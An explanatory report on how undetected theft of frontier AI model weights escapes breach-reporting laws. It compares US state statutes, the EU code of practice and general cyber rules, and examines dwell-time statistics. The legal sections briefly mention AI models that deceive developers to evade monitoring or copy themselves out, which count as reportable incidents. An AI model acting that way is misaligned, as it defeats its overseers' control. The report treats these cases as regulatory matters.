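# Undetected intrusions and the limits of breach reporting for AI model weights

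## How an intrusion becomes a report

Breach reporting laws require organisations to tell a public authority about security incidents they know of. Most of these laws were developed for personal data, such as health and payment records. More recently, legislators have begun to write similar requirements for companies that develop frontier AI models, the most capable models of their time. These companies might have to report the theft of a model's weights, the data that gives the model its abilities. An authority can respond to a theft only after someone discovers it, and skilled thieves put much of their effort into avoiding detection.

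An intrusion is any unauthorised access to an organisation's systems, whether or not anyone notices it. Exfiltration is the movement of data out of the systems where it belongs. The two often occur together, but an intruder can look around for months without taking anything, and an employee who is authorised to open a file can exfiltrate it without an intrusion.

### Model weights and why a state would copy them

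Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns in training. Anyone with a copy and suitable hardware and software can run the model. A frontier model's weights fill terabytes of storage, but a computer can copy them like any other data.

Model weights attract thieves because they cost far more to make than to use. In a study of how to protect weights, RAND (2024), a US research organisation, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Anyone who wanted to reproduce such a model would need that computing power, plus the training data and the developers' technical improvements. A thief with the weights needs only enough computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the structure that engineers fix before training starts. RAND then estimated the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per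 thousand tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one), and a thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights themselves. Those models are now old and prices have changed, but the ratio between the two costs matters more than the exact figures. A thief who runs a private copy also avoids the refusals and monitoring that customers encounter when they use the developer's service.

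A government has uses for a strong model that a commercial rival does not. In a statement on open-weights models, which anyone can download, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warned that China's army could use a model in drones and its Ministry of State Security could use one for surveillance. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument, and its example was a model trained in secret, but a stolen one would serve the same purposes. Code-breaking is another possible use. Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* reported that, according to US officials, OpenAI and Anthropic had developed software able to break some of the encryption that protects financial systems, communications and national security information. The US National Security Agency (NSA) also warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted material in the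 hope of reading it later. The officials did not regard the threat as immediate or widespread, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*.

There is firmer evidence that organisations in China want what American models can do. MeriTalk's *CISA, NSA, FBI Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Targeting US Models* reports that three US agencies issued a warning in September 2026 about six Chinese AI companies. The agencies said the companies had sent millions of queries to American models since at least late 2024 and used the answers to train their own models, a technique known as distillation. They thought the Chinese government was probably aware of this. Distillation goes through the developer's own service, so the developer has some record of the queries, even when the companies spread them across many platforms. It also produces an imitation of the model,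 whereas someone who copies the weights has the model itself and can run it without sending the developer any more queries.

An intruder who steals model weights takes a copy, so the original stays in place, the service keeps running and no employee finds anything missing. The developer cannot undo the loss by changing a password, because the copy works without the developer's systems. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked irreversibly, citing press coverage of a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. Both leaks came to light because copies appeared on the internet. An intelligence service has good reason to keep its copy secret, since publishing it would give other countries the same advantage.

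### The four steps

Between an intrusion and a report stand four steps, and an event that drops out at any one of them never reaches the authority.

**Someone must notice the intrusion.** An engineer may be puzzled by a login, a security program may raise an alarm, or an outsider such as a police force or security firm may discover it. Sometimes the attacker makes contact. The security firm Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) describes intruders who stayed inside networks for more than a year. Such intruders prefer legitimate credentials to custom malware and use tools already on the system, so that their activity looks like routine administration. They also occupy edge devices, the firewalls and gateways at the border of a network, which often cannot run security software.

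**Evidence must show what the intruder took.** Scoping is the step of establishing from evidence what an intruder reached and took. It relies mainly on logs, which are automatic records of events such as logins, file reads and network connections. A log covers only what its own system can register. Mandiant gives the example of intruders who never log in to the server whose data they want, but copy its entire virtual disk from the software layer that runs many virtual servers on one physical machine. The server's own log then has no entry for the copying. Other intruders clear logs or disguise their changes to files, and companies routinely delete old logs, often before anyone has a reason to read them. Scoping is demanding for model weights because proving that an intruder was inside the network does not prove that the weights left it.

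**The event must meet a legal definition.** Each law has a reporting trigger, the fact or state of knowledge that starts the duty to report, which varies by law. A definition that required injury to people could leave out a secret copy of the weights that had not yet hurt anyone.

**The organisation must file a report.** Someone with authority has to decide that the reporting duty applies and send the report. Lawyers may advise waiting until the facts are clearer, and executives may prefer to keep the intrusion secret.

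The first two steps concern what the organisation knows, and the last two concern what it does with that knowledge. Legislators have a good deal of power over the last two, since they can widen a definition, shorten a deadline or raise the fine for staying silent. But none of those changes gives a security team any information about an intrusion it didn't detect.

### Three cases that look the same from outside

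When a developer reports nothing to an authority, there may have been no theft. If there was one, the lack of a report can have come about in three different ways.

The developer may never have noticed the breach. Its executives could then truthfully swear under oath that they know of no theft, and there would be no wrongdoing to punish, at least under a law that requires companies to report only what they know.

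Alternatively, staff noticed something but did not understand it. Mandiant's account of criminal partnerships shows how easily this happens. One group gains a foothold through something that looks trivial, such as a fake browser update, then passes the access to a second group that does the serious damage. The median time between foothold and handoff was 22 seconds in 2025, down from more than eight hours in 2022. A security team that treats the first alert as minor, cleans the laptop and moves on has missed the significance of the intrusion, and a spy would benefit from the same mistake.

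Mandiant warns that when missing logs leave a victim unable to show what an intruder took, the victim may have to assume the worst and disclose a theft on that basis, so the authority may hear of a larger loss than the one that occurred. This practice probably would not carry over to model weights. Mandiant is concerned with losses that make customers lose trust in a company, and those customers will want to know whether their records are safe. Few people outside an AI developer are in a position to ask whether its weights are safe, so a developer that finds an intruder near the weights but no sign of copying can more easily convince itself that nothing happened.

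In the third case, the company understood the breach and withheld it. This is sometimes lawful, because the event falls outside the legal definition or no law applies. When withholding clearly breaks the law, penalties, inspections and protection for employees who speak up can help. Public debate about breach reporting tends to picture a company guilty of hiding a breach.

Unreported attacks are easy to confuse with undetected ones, even in good evidence. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed mentioned that the vast majority of highly resourced state attacks they were aware of had never become public. Somebody had detected these attacks, since the experts knew of them. Some victims presumably knew and kept quiet, or told an authority in confidence. In other instances, an intelligence agency may have known while the victim did not. Attacks that nobody detected are additional,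 and interviews cannot show how many there were. Outsiders also cannot check the testimony. It does support RAND's modest conclusion that anyone who judges the frequency of advanced attacks from the known ones will set it too low.

### Intruders who announce themselves and intruders who do not

Much of the public's idea of a cyberattack comes from ransomware, malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so that the attackers can demand payment for restoring them. Victims usually notice ransomware because their files stop opening and the attackers want them to know why, so that they will pay. In 44% of the ransomware cases that Mandiant investigated in 2025, the victim learned of the attack from the attackers. Criminals who steal data and threaten to publish it must also contact the victim sooner or later.

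Spies gain most from a stolen secret while its owner believes it is safe, and an intruder who remains undetected can return for the next version. In Mandiant's 2025 cases, the median espionage intrusion lasted 122 days before discovery, compared with 14 days across all cases. Both figures exclude intrusions that nobody discovered.

A criminal who copied weights to sell them privately would have the same motive as a spy to keep the theft secret. But criminals and spies usually differ in how they choose victims and how much they can spend. An opportunistic criminal looks for easy targets and moves on from well-defended ones, while a state service may want one particular company's data and can keep trying for years.

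RAND's scale of attackers, which *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reproduces from the earlier study, gives rough figures for the difference. A professional working opportunistically is comparable to one capable person with several weeks and up to $10,000. A criminal syndicate resembles ten experienced people with several months and up to $1 million. A standard operation by a leading state service is on the order of 100 people working for a year with up to $10 million, plus advantages that money alone does not buy, such as legal cover and the ability to intercept communications. RAND thinks that the top cyber powers can each run more than 100 of these a year. They can also run a handful of top-priority operations, with 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion. These are expert judgements meant to rank attackers roughly, and the categories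 overlap. Less capable attackers may also be catching up. Anthropic (2026), in a threat intelligence report on misuse of its models, warned that AI lets attackers work faster, against more targets and with fewer resources.

AI developers seem better prepared for criminals than for nation-state hackers. Gupta, relaying a Financial Times report, wrote that security reviews placed Anthropic and OpenAI at or below the third of RAND's five security levels, the level meant to stop criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders. The Financial Times relied on two people familiar with the matter, and Daily Sabah noted that Reuters could not verify the account. Anthropic gave a similar assessment in an August risk report, acknowledging that its protections were insufficient against nation-state hackers using advanced methods. It did not believe that any leading developer had reached the required standard.

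This means a capable intelligence service could plausibly copy a frontier model's weights, though it does not show that any state has. Such a service would try hard to go unnoticed and, if noticed, to keep the victim from understanding what it had done. Reporting duties begin only once a victim knows enough about a theft, so how much can they reveal about thefts that never get past the first or second step?

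## What the law requires when model weights are copied

A developer's duty to report a copied model depends on the details of the law that applies: which events count, what the developer must know before the deadline starts, how long the deadline is, who receives the report and what the developer risks by not reporting. Three American states have written reporting laws for frontier AI developers. The European Union has a code of practice that developers can choose to sign, and broader rules on cyber incidents apply to some of the same companies.

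A hypothetical theft shows how each of these laws applies. In March 2027 an intruder copies the complete weights of a frontier model to a server outside the developer's network, and nobody notices. On 3 April 2028 an engineer finds a strange entry in an old log. By 10 April the security team has reconstructed the transfer and has good reason to believe that the weights left the network. On 20 April the executives formally conclude that a theft took place. The developer doesn't know who holds the copy and knows of no harm to anyone.

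All of these rules count the deadline from when the developer learns or decides something, so the developer missed no reporting deadline during the thirteen months when it didn't know about the theft. Some laws in other fields, such as the US rule on health records, treat an organisation as knowing what it would have learned through reasonable diligence. It is unclear whether the rules cover the theft at all and, if they do, from which day in April 2028 the deadline is counted.

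### California's injury test

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026 to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, a scale that only the largest training runs reach. The statute, reproduced in the AGORA archive of AI legislation as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires them to report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. These incidents include unauthorised access to, modification of, or exfiltration of a frontier model's weights, but only if the event "results in death or bodily injury". A bill analysis from the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee uses the same wording.

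Because of that condition, the developer in the example has no duty under SB 53 to tell the state, even though on 10 April 2028 it has good reason to believe that a stranger has its model. The duty would arise only if the developer discovered that the theft had injured somebody. Shortening the clause to "theft of model weights" makes the duty look far wider than it is.

The rest of the definition doesn't cover the theft of weights either. It includes harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass, a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, and certain kinds of deception by a model. Losses above $1 billion, including losses of intangible property, count under catastrophic risk only if they come from an incident in which a frontier model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without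 meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. A model does none of these things when a spy copies its weights, so the theft doesn't qualify, however much the weights cost.

The clause on deception requires a developer to report a model that deceives it to get around its controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, if the episode shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. A developer might therefore have to report a model that tricked its way past security and copied itself out, even if nobody was hurt. If a foreign intelligence service stole the same weights, the developer would have no duty to report it unless the theft led to injury. California's legislators could evidently have based the duty to report theft on risk as well.

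When weights are stolen secretly, the injury condition is hard to satisfy even after someone has been hurt, because the developer cannot monitor the stolen copy. One injured person would be enough, and the Act sets no minimum severity. But to discover a reportable incident, the developer would have to learn that somebody was injured, that the thief's use of a model led to the injury, and that the model was its own. If a state service used the copy for surveillance or code-breaking, an outsider might never be able to trace any injury to the theft.

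SB 53 also has a faster deadline, which requires a developer to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours of finding that a critical safety incident is about to kill or seriously injure someone. Read literally, this deadline applies to a theft only if the theft is already a critical safety incident. Suppose the developer learned in May 2028 that a terrorist group had the copy and was asking it about nerve agents. A literal reader could argue that the developer owed no report under the Act until someone was hurt. A court might reject that reading, and it is hard to imagine a company's lawyers recommending silence in that situation.

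Without some limit, the definition would cover an employee who opened a weights file without permission and closed it again, and the state could receive many reports of little interest. The findings at the start of the Act describe incident reporting as a way to monitor the effects of AI after deployment, and an injury test suits that purpose. But they also describe it as a way to inform authorities promptly about emerging risks to public safety, and a frontier model held by unknown people is surely such a risk. A threshold based on how much of the model left the network would have excluded the trivial cases and still covered the serious ones.

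Other parts of the Act apply to the theft but don't require the developer to report it. Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million must publish and comply with a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from transfer by insiders or outsiders. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about that compliance. A developer could therefore stay silent about the theft without breaking the law, but might break it by announcing that its framework had kept its weights safe. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from these large developers, including for failing to report an incident that the Act requires them to report. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but the Act sets no penalty for failing to do so.

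The whistleblower part of the Act has a wider definition of a critical safety incident, which also counts thefts of weights that lead to damage to or loss of property. This definition only helps determine which employees have the special protections, namely those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of such incidents. The protections cover disclosures about violations of the Act or about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Failing to report a theft that hurt nobody is not a violation, so an employee who objected to the company's silence would have to argue that the theft created such a danger, show some other breach of the Act, or rely on California's general whistleblower law.

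The Act requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by January 2027 and every year after that, whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. This requirement does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident.

### New York before and after the amendment

New York's legislature first wrote a much broader duty. The Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, as passed in 2025, gave large developers 72 hours to report a "safety incident" to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division, according to a summary in the National Law Review. A safety incident was either a known case of critical harm, meaning mass casualties or at least $1 billion in damage, or one of several listed events that gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of such harm. The list included theft, misappropriation,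 inadvertent release, unauthorised access and escape of model weights. The 72 hours began when the developer learned of the incident, or learned enough to reasonably believe one had occurred. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025, and theft of weights is still on the list in the signed statute, according to another National Law Review summary.

Under that text, the developer in the example would probably have had to report by 13 April 2028. It could have argued that a theft by an unknown party is not demonstrable evidence of risk. That argument is weak if the developer itself considers the model dangerous without safeguards, since the thief can run it without them, but stronger if the model is older and little better than what anyone can download. Either way, the developer and the state would have been arguing about risk within days of the discovery, without having to wait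 for someone to be harmed.

That text never took effect. New York governors can sign a bill on condition that the legislature then passes a second one, known as a chapter amendment, with negotiated changes. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, Hochul reportedly threatened to replace the entire bill with California's law or veto it, and she then negotiated a compromise with its sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores. She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

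The amendment replaced the earlier article with the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which adopts California's definition of a critical safety incident. Accessing, modifying or exfiltrating weights now counts only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury as a result. The new definition drops the word "theft" and no longer includes inadvertent release, which would have covered an employee who published the weights by mistake. Only the clause on deceptive models, which also comes from California, keeps New York's earlier approach of requiring reports based on risk. In the example, the developer does not have to report to New York.

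The reporting deadline changed less. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reproduces Hochul's signing memo, which described a deadline of 72 hours from a determination that an incident had occurred. A developer could have delayed that deadline by postponing the meeting at which its executives reached a conclusion. The final statute restored the earlier bill's standard by starting the 72 hours either from a determination or when the developer learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred.

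If the theft in the example had injured someone and the developer knew it, the deadline would depend on which of these two starting points applied. It would be 13 April, three days after the security team had its evidence, or 23 April, three days after the executives made their determination. The statute does not state which applies when the two differ. The earlier date makes more sense. A reasonable belief nearly always comes before a formal determination, so mentioning it would add nothing if the later date applied. California's SB 53 does not define "discovering". If it meant the day the security team understood what had happened, a Californian report would be due on 25 April.

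The report goes to a new office within New York's Department of Financial Services, which otherwise regulates banks and insurers. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the department must also let members of the public report critical safety incidents. Someone outside the company who came across the stolen weights could therefore alert the state, although the statute lets the office decide whether to review such a tip. *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, reports that the amendments cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, and for later violations from $30 million to $3 million. As in California, the penalties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

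From January 2028, New York's law requires the office to produce a yearly report with any changes to the law that it recommends, and it could recommend changing the definition so that thefts count again.

### Illinois and the option of a federal rule

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) contains California's death-or-injury condition word for word, so the developer in the example would owe Illinois no report either. LegiScan's legislative tracking page, *IL SB0315* (2026), shows that the bill passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 in May 2026, and lists an effective date of 1 January 2027.

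For incidents that do count, Illinois has the clearest trigger of the three states. The 72-hour deadline starts only when the developer learns enough to establish a reasonable belief that one has occurred, so the developer cannot delay it by postponing a formal determination. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the same deadline in the law as enacted. Reports go to both the attorney general and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the penalties match New York's. From 2028, Illinois also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance with their safety frameworks, which must cover the protection of unreleased weights. An auditor might find signs of a theft, but the Act does not make that finding a reportable incident.

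In all three states, an authority can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting requirements are at least substantially equivalent to the state's, and a developer can then comply with state reporting rules by following it. A federal rule that covered thefts without injury would meet that standard, because the states accept stricter requirements. It would also have to address catastrophic risk from AI, so a general law on cyber incidents probably would not qualify. Of the three, only New York requires a developer that takes this route to send the state a copy of each federal report.

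SB 53 also does not apply where federal law overrides it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body. A developer working on a secret government project might therefore have a contractual reason not to report a theft to California, even one that had injured people.

### The European code of practice

In the EU, a theft of model weights can count as a serious incident even if it injures no one. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. The Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, or disruption of critical infrastructure. On that definition alone, a developer could argue that the secret copying of its weights had not yet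 led to any of these.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission in 2025, is more specific. Signing it is voluntary, and developers that sign can use it to demonstrate compliance with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, but Meta refused. Under Measure 9.3 of the code's safety and security chapter, a signatory must send a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach, including the exfiltration of model weights, within five days of becoming aware of its model's involvement. The deadline for a death is ten days. The American states require developers to report a theft of weights only when there is also a death or an injury.

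The code's glossary defines exfiltration as access to weights or associated assets in secure storage, or their transfer out of it, by the model itself or by an unauthorised actor. This includes an intruder reading the weights without moving them.

The wording of Measure 9.3 fits ordinary theft awkwardly, however. The duty applies where the "involvement" of the signatory's model leads, directly or indirectly, to the breach. That language fits a model that someone used to carry out a cyberattack, or one that copied itself out. In an ordinary theft, the model is stolen but does nothing to cause the theft. A developer that wanted to avoid reporting could claim that its model was not involved in the sense the measure requires, and that the five-day reporting period never began.

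This reading is possible but not very convincing. The code's drafters wrote "(self-)exfiltration", which suggests that they meant both a model that removes itself and a model that someone else removes. The glossary also refers to an unauthorised actor, which would be largely unnecessary if the measure did not cover thefts by outsiders. On the better reading, the developer in the example must report by 15 April 2028, five days after its security team understood what had happened. It could not wait for certainty, because the measure also applies when a signatory suspects the link with reasonable likelihood. Still, the drafters could have avoided the doubt by requiring a report when a signatory becomes aware that its weights have left secure storage.

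A developer that did not sign the code is less able to know what the Act requires of it, but the Act still applies to it. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fines are for breaches of the Act, so signing the code does not expose a company to additional fines. The Commission could treat a signatory's failure to report as evidence that the company had not met its legal duty, but against a company that never signed, it would first have to show that a theft without known harm is a serious incident.

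### General rules on cyber incidents

Rules written without AI in mind can cover a silent theft more readily than the state AI laws do because they focus on the security breach itself, though each has gaps.

Companies with shares on the US stock market must disclose a material cybersecurity incident on Form 8-K, a public filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). An incident is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Under Item 1.05 of the form, the company must file within four business days of determining that the incident is material, and it must make that determination without unreasonable delay after discovering the incident. Neither the engineer's discovery nor the executives' conclusion that a theft happened starts the four days. Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates*, an article for companies preparing for new reporting duties,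 makes clear that this filing would remain due alongside those duties.

The materiality test could keep a large technology company from having to report stolen weights. Even the reported training cost of Gemini Ultra is small for Google's parent Alphabet, whose yearly revenue runs to hundreds of billions of dollars, and a silent theft does not reduce that revenue. Investors might still care a great deal that a rival had the company's best model, and the SEC expects companies to consider damage to their competitiveness and reputation as well as the direct cost. The developer in the example could reasonably decide either way. If its executives decided on 20 April that the theft was material, the filing would be due on 26 April, unless the US attorney general found that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety and allowed a delay. That exception might well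 apply if a foreign state had obtained a frontier model. Privately held developers do not have this duty to file.

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) would cover the theft more directly. Congress passed it in 2022, but companies have no duty to report until the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issues a final rule. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) reports that CISA sent the rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026, and that on 11 November it was still under review and its final provisions and effective date were unknown. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) gave early 2027 as the expected effective date.

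Under the proposal, a covered company must tell CISA about a substantial cyber incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it occurred. A substantial loss of confidentiality is enough, and an outsider copying a company's most valuable secret is a clear example. If the rule took effect as proposed and covered the developer, the report in the example would be due on 13 April. It is uncertain whether the rule would cover the developer. Information technology is among the 16 sectors, and the proposal mostly exempts small businesses, so a large AI developer would probably be covered. But industry and members of Congress objected to the breadth of the proposal, and Mondaq notes that CISA may redefine who falls under it. The statute itself sets the 72-hour deadline, which is much less likely to change.

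CIRCIA sets no fixed fine for failing to report. If CISA suspects that a company has not reported an incident, it can request information, then issue a subpoena, and finally refer the matter to the attorney general, who can sue to enforce the subpoena. CISA can take these steps only if it hears about the theft from someone else.

Europe's general cybersecurity law, the NIS2 directive, requires companies in listed sectors to send the national authority or its cyber emergency team an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident and a fuller notification within 72 hours. An incident is significant if it has caused, or could cause, severe disruption of services, financial loss to the company or considerable damage to others. For cloud providers and certain other digital businesses, a 2024 Commission regulation also counts an incident as significant if it has caused,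 or could cause, the exfiltration of trade secrets, which would almost certainly include secret weights. AI development is not a listed sector. A company that trains models is covered if it also sells cloud services, but whether a pure AI laboratory is covered depends on whether national authorities regard its online service as cloud computing. Member states must provide for fines of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover for the most important companies.

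A developer with US military contracts may also have to report cyber incidents to the Department of War. According to Mondaq, cleared defence contractors must do so within 72 hours.

### The rules side by side

The table's last column applies each rule to the hypothetical theft, in which an intruder copies the weights in March 2027 and the developer realizes this on 10 April 2028 but knows of no harm.

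| Rule | When theft of weights counts | What starts the deadline | Deadline | Recipient | Penalty for not reporting | The invented theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Only if it results in death or bodily injury | Discovering the incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | Office of Emergency Services | Up to $1 million per violation, large developers only | No report due |
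| New York RAISE Act as signed in December 2025 (never in force) | If it shows an increased risk of critical harm | Learning of the incident, or facts supporting a reasonable belief | 72 hours | Attorney general and state homeland security division | Up to $10 million, then $30 million | Probably due 13 April |
| New York RAISE Act as amended (from 1 January 2027) | Only if it results in death or bodily injury | A determination, or facts supporting a reasonable belief | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Up to $1 million, then $3 million, large developers only | No report due |
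| Illinois SB 315 (from 1 January 2027) | Only if it results in death or bodily injury | Facts supporting a reasonable belief | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | Emergency management agency and attorney general | Up to $1 million, then $3 million, large developers only | No report due |
| EU Code of Practice, Measure 9.3 (voluntary) | Yes, with some doubt over the word "involvement" | Becoming aware of the model's involvement | 5 days | AI Office | None under the code; fines under the AI Act of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Due 15 April, on the better reading |
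| SEC Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | If material to investors | Determining that the incident is material | 4 business days | The public, through the SEC | SEC enforcement action | Due 26 April if the company decides on 20 April that the theft is material |
| CIRCIA, as proposed (final rule pending in November 2026) | If it is a substantial loss of confidentiality | A reasonable belief that the incident occurred | 72 hours | CISA | Subpoena, then a civil lawsuit | Due 13 April if the rule is in force and covers the developer |
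| NIS2 | If significant; for cloud providers, exfiltration of trade secrets is enough | Becoming aware of the incident | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for a notification | National authority or cyber emergency team | Up to €10 million or 2% of turnover for the most important companies | Warning due 11 April and notification 13 April, if the developer is in a listed sector |

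## What dwell-time statistics measure

In the invented example, thirteen months passed before an engineer noticed anything. The usual measure of how long real intruders stay hidden is dwell time, the number of days between an intruder's first access and the discovery of the intrusion. The best-known figures come from M-Trends, a report that Mandiant, now part of Google Cloud, has published since 2010. Its latest median, the 14 days mentioned earlier, leaves out intrusions that nobody discovered and depends on which kinds of attacker Mandiant's clients faced that year. It is therefore not a reliable forecast of how soon a developer would learn of stolen weights.

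### How Mandiant counts the days

Mandiant's statistics describe the intrusion investigations that organisations hire it to carry out. *M-Trends 2026* (2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of work in 2025 and counts the cases in which Mandiant identified targeted attack activity.

Investigators calculate dwell time for each case as the number of days the intruder was present before detection. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2018* counts from the "first evidence of compromise" and reports the median, because a few very long stays would distort an average. In the 2017 cases, stays ranged from less than a week to more than 2,000 days, with a median of 101. The median would have been the same if the longest stay had lasted only 200 days. It describes an ordinary case well, but anyone worried about a single patient thief needs to know about the longest stays.

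Counting from the first evidence makes some stays look shorter than they were. If an intruder entered in January and the oldest surviving trace dates from October, investigators may have to start counting in October. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2025 Report* (2025) acknowledges that the firm could not determine how the intruder first got in for 34% of the 2024 intrusions, and suggests that gaps in logging and detection were part of the reason. The problem is worst for the longest stays, such as those involving the BRICKSTORM backdoor, which averaged 393 days.

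Mandiant assigns each case to the year of its investigation, regardless of when the intruder arrived. The theft in the example would therefore be missing from the 2027 statistics. If the developer hired Mandiant, the theft would appear in the 2028 statistics with a dwell time of about thirteen months. If the engineer had overlooked the log entry, it would not have appeared in any year's statistics.

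The yearly figures don't all cover the same length of time. The 2017 figures cover the twelve months from October 2016 to September 2017, while the 2021 median of 21 days covers the fifteen months from October 2020 to December 2021 (Google Cloud, 2022). This matters little for a fall from 146 days to 14, but it is a reason to be cautious about a change of one or two days.

Dwell time also measures an intruder's presence, not theft. Roughly 40% of the 2025 incidents involved data theft, according to SecurityWeek's *M-Trends 2026* (2026). In the rest, the intruder may have wanted something else or run out of time.

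Mandiant's clients are not a random sample of victims. The firm wrote in 2018 that its market position would tend to skew its figures towards organisations that learned of an intrusion from a third party, because an organisation that missed an intrusion is less likely to trust itself to investigate it. SecurityWeek (2024) cautioned that the figures are not complete global statistics but considered them useful for general trends. A frontier AI developer with a large security team might never become a client, and one that competes with Google might prefer another firm.

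### Who discovers the intrusion

Mandiant separates internal detection, in which an organisation discovers an intrusion itself, from external notification, in which an outsider tells it. The outsider may be a police force, a security firm, a business partner or the attacker, who usually does so through a ransom note. In 2025, organisations discovered the intrusion themselves in 52% of cases, outside organisations told them in 34%, and attackers told them in 14%. In ransomware cases, the shares were 41%, 15% and 44% respectively.

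The table gives the medians in days for the past decade. The figures up to 2024 are Mandiant's own. The 2025 split between 9 and 25 days comes from a CSO Online article that longform.social reposted.

| Year of investigations | Median, all cases | Median, victim discovered it | Median, someone else told the victim | Share the victim discovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 146 | 56 | 320 | 47% |
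| 2016 | 99 | 80 | 107 | 53% |
| 2017 | 101 | 57.5 | 186 | 62% |
| 2018 | 78 | 50.5 | 184 | 59% |
| 2019 | 56 | 30 | 141 | 47% |
| 2020 | 24 | 12 | 73 | 59% |
| 2021 | 21 | 18 | 28 | 53% |
| 2022 | 16 | 13 | 19 | 37% |
| 2023 | 10 | 9 | 13 | 46% |
| 2024 | 11 | 10 | 11 | 43% |
| 2025 | 14 | 9 | 25 | 52% |

The long decline in median dwell time means that when Mandiant's clients discover an intrusion, they now do so much sooner than in 2011, when the series began and the median was 416 days. Mandiant described the rise in 2024 as the first since its reports began, although its series has a small rise in 2017, from 99 to 101 days.

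The column for external notification is harder to interpret because it mixes helpful outsiders with extortionists. For 2024, Mandiant's *M-Trends 2025* (Kutscher, 2025) gives separate medians of 26 days when an outside organisation told the victim and 5 days when the attacker did. The combined median is the 11 days in the table. It is unclear whether the 25 days for 2025 includes ransom notes. If it does, the median for external notification more than doubled in a year. If it doesn't, the figure should be compared with 26 days, and it barely changed. The overall median of 14 days is compatible with either reading.

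Kutscher took the rise in internal detection from 43% to 52% as a sign that organisations are getting better at seeing what happens inside their own networks. That may be so, but the share has moved between 37% and 62% since 2015 with no steady trend, so one year's rise is weak evidence of improvement.

The gap between 9 and 25 days also doesn't measure how much time a better security team would save. Outsiders such as the police can only be the first to discover intrusions that the victims haven't already detected, and those are likely to be the better hidden ones.

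### Intrusions that nobody discovers

These missing cases cause the most serious bias, which is easiest to see with invented numbers. Suppose criminals break into 60 organisations and spies break into another 40. All of the criminals' victims discover the intrusion after 10 days. Fifteen of the spies' victims discover it after 120 days, and the other 25 never do.

Investigators can therefore count 75 cases, sixty crimes that lasted 10 days each and fifteen espionage cases that lasted 120 days each. They correctly calculate a median of 120 days for espionage and 10 days overall, because most of the cases are crimes.

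Ranking all forty spies by dwell time puts the 25 undiscovered ones last, because their dwell time has no end. The median falls between the 20th and 21st spies. Since only fifteen were discovered, neither of these two was, and the true median for espionage has no finite value. A reader of the published figure would think that a typical spy lasts four months, although most are never caught.

The overall median stays at 10 days even when all 100 intrusions are included, because the 50th and 51st by dwell time are both criminal intrusions. So an overall median can be accurate while most intrusions in one category go undiscovered.

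A category of intrusions has a finite median dwell time only if victims eventually discover more than half of them. If they discover half or fewer, the true median can't be calculated from the discovered cases, however carefully those are analyzed. Even when victims discover more than half, the true median is longer than the published one, sometimes by a lot.

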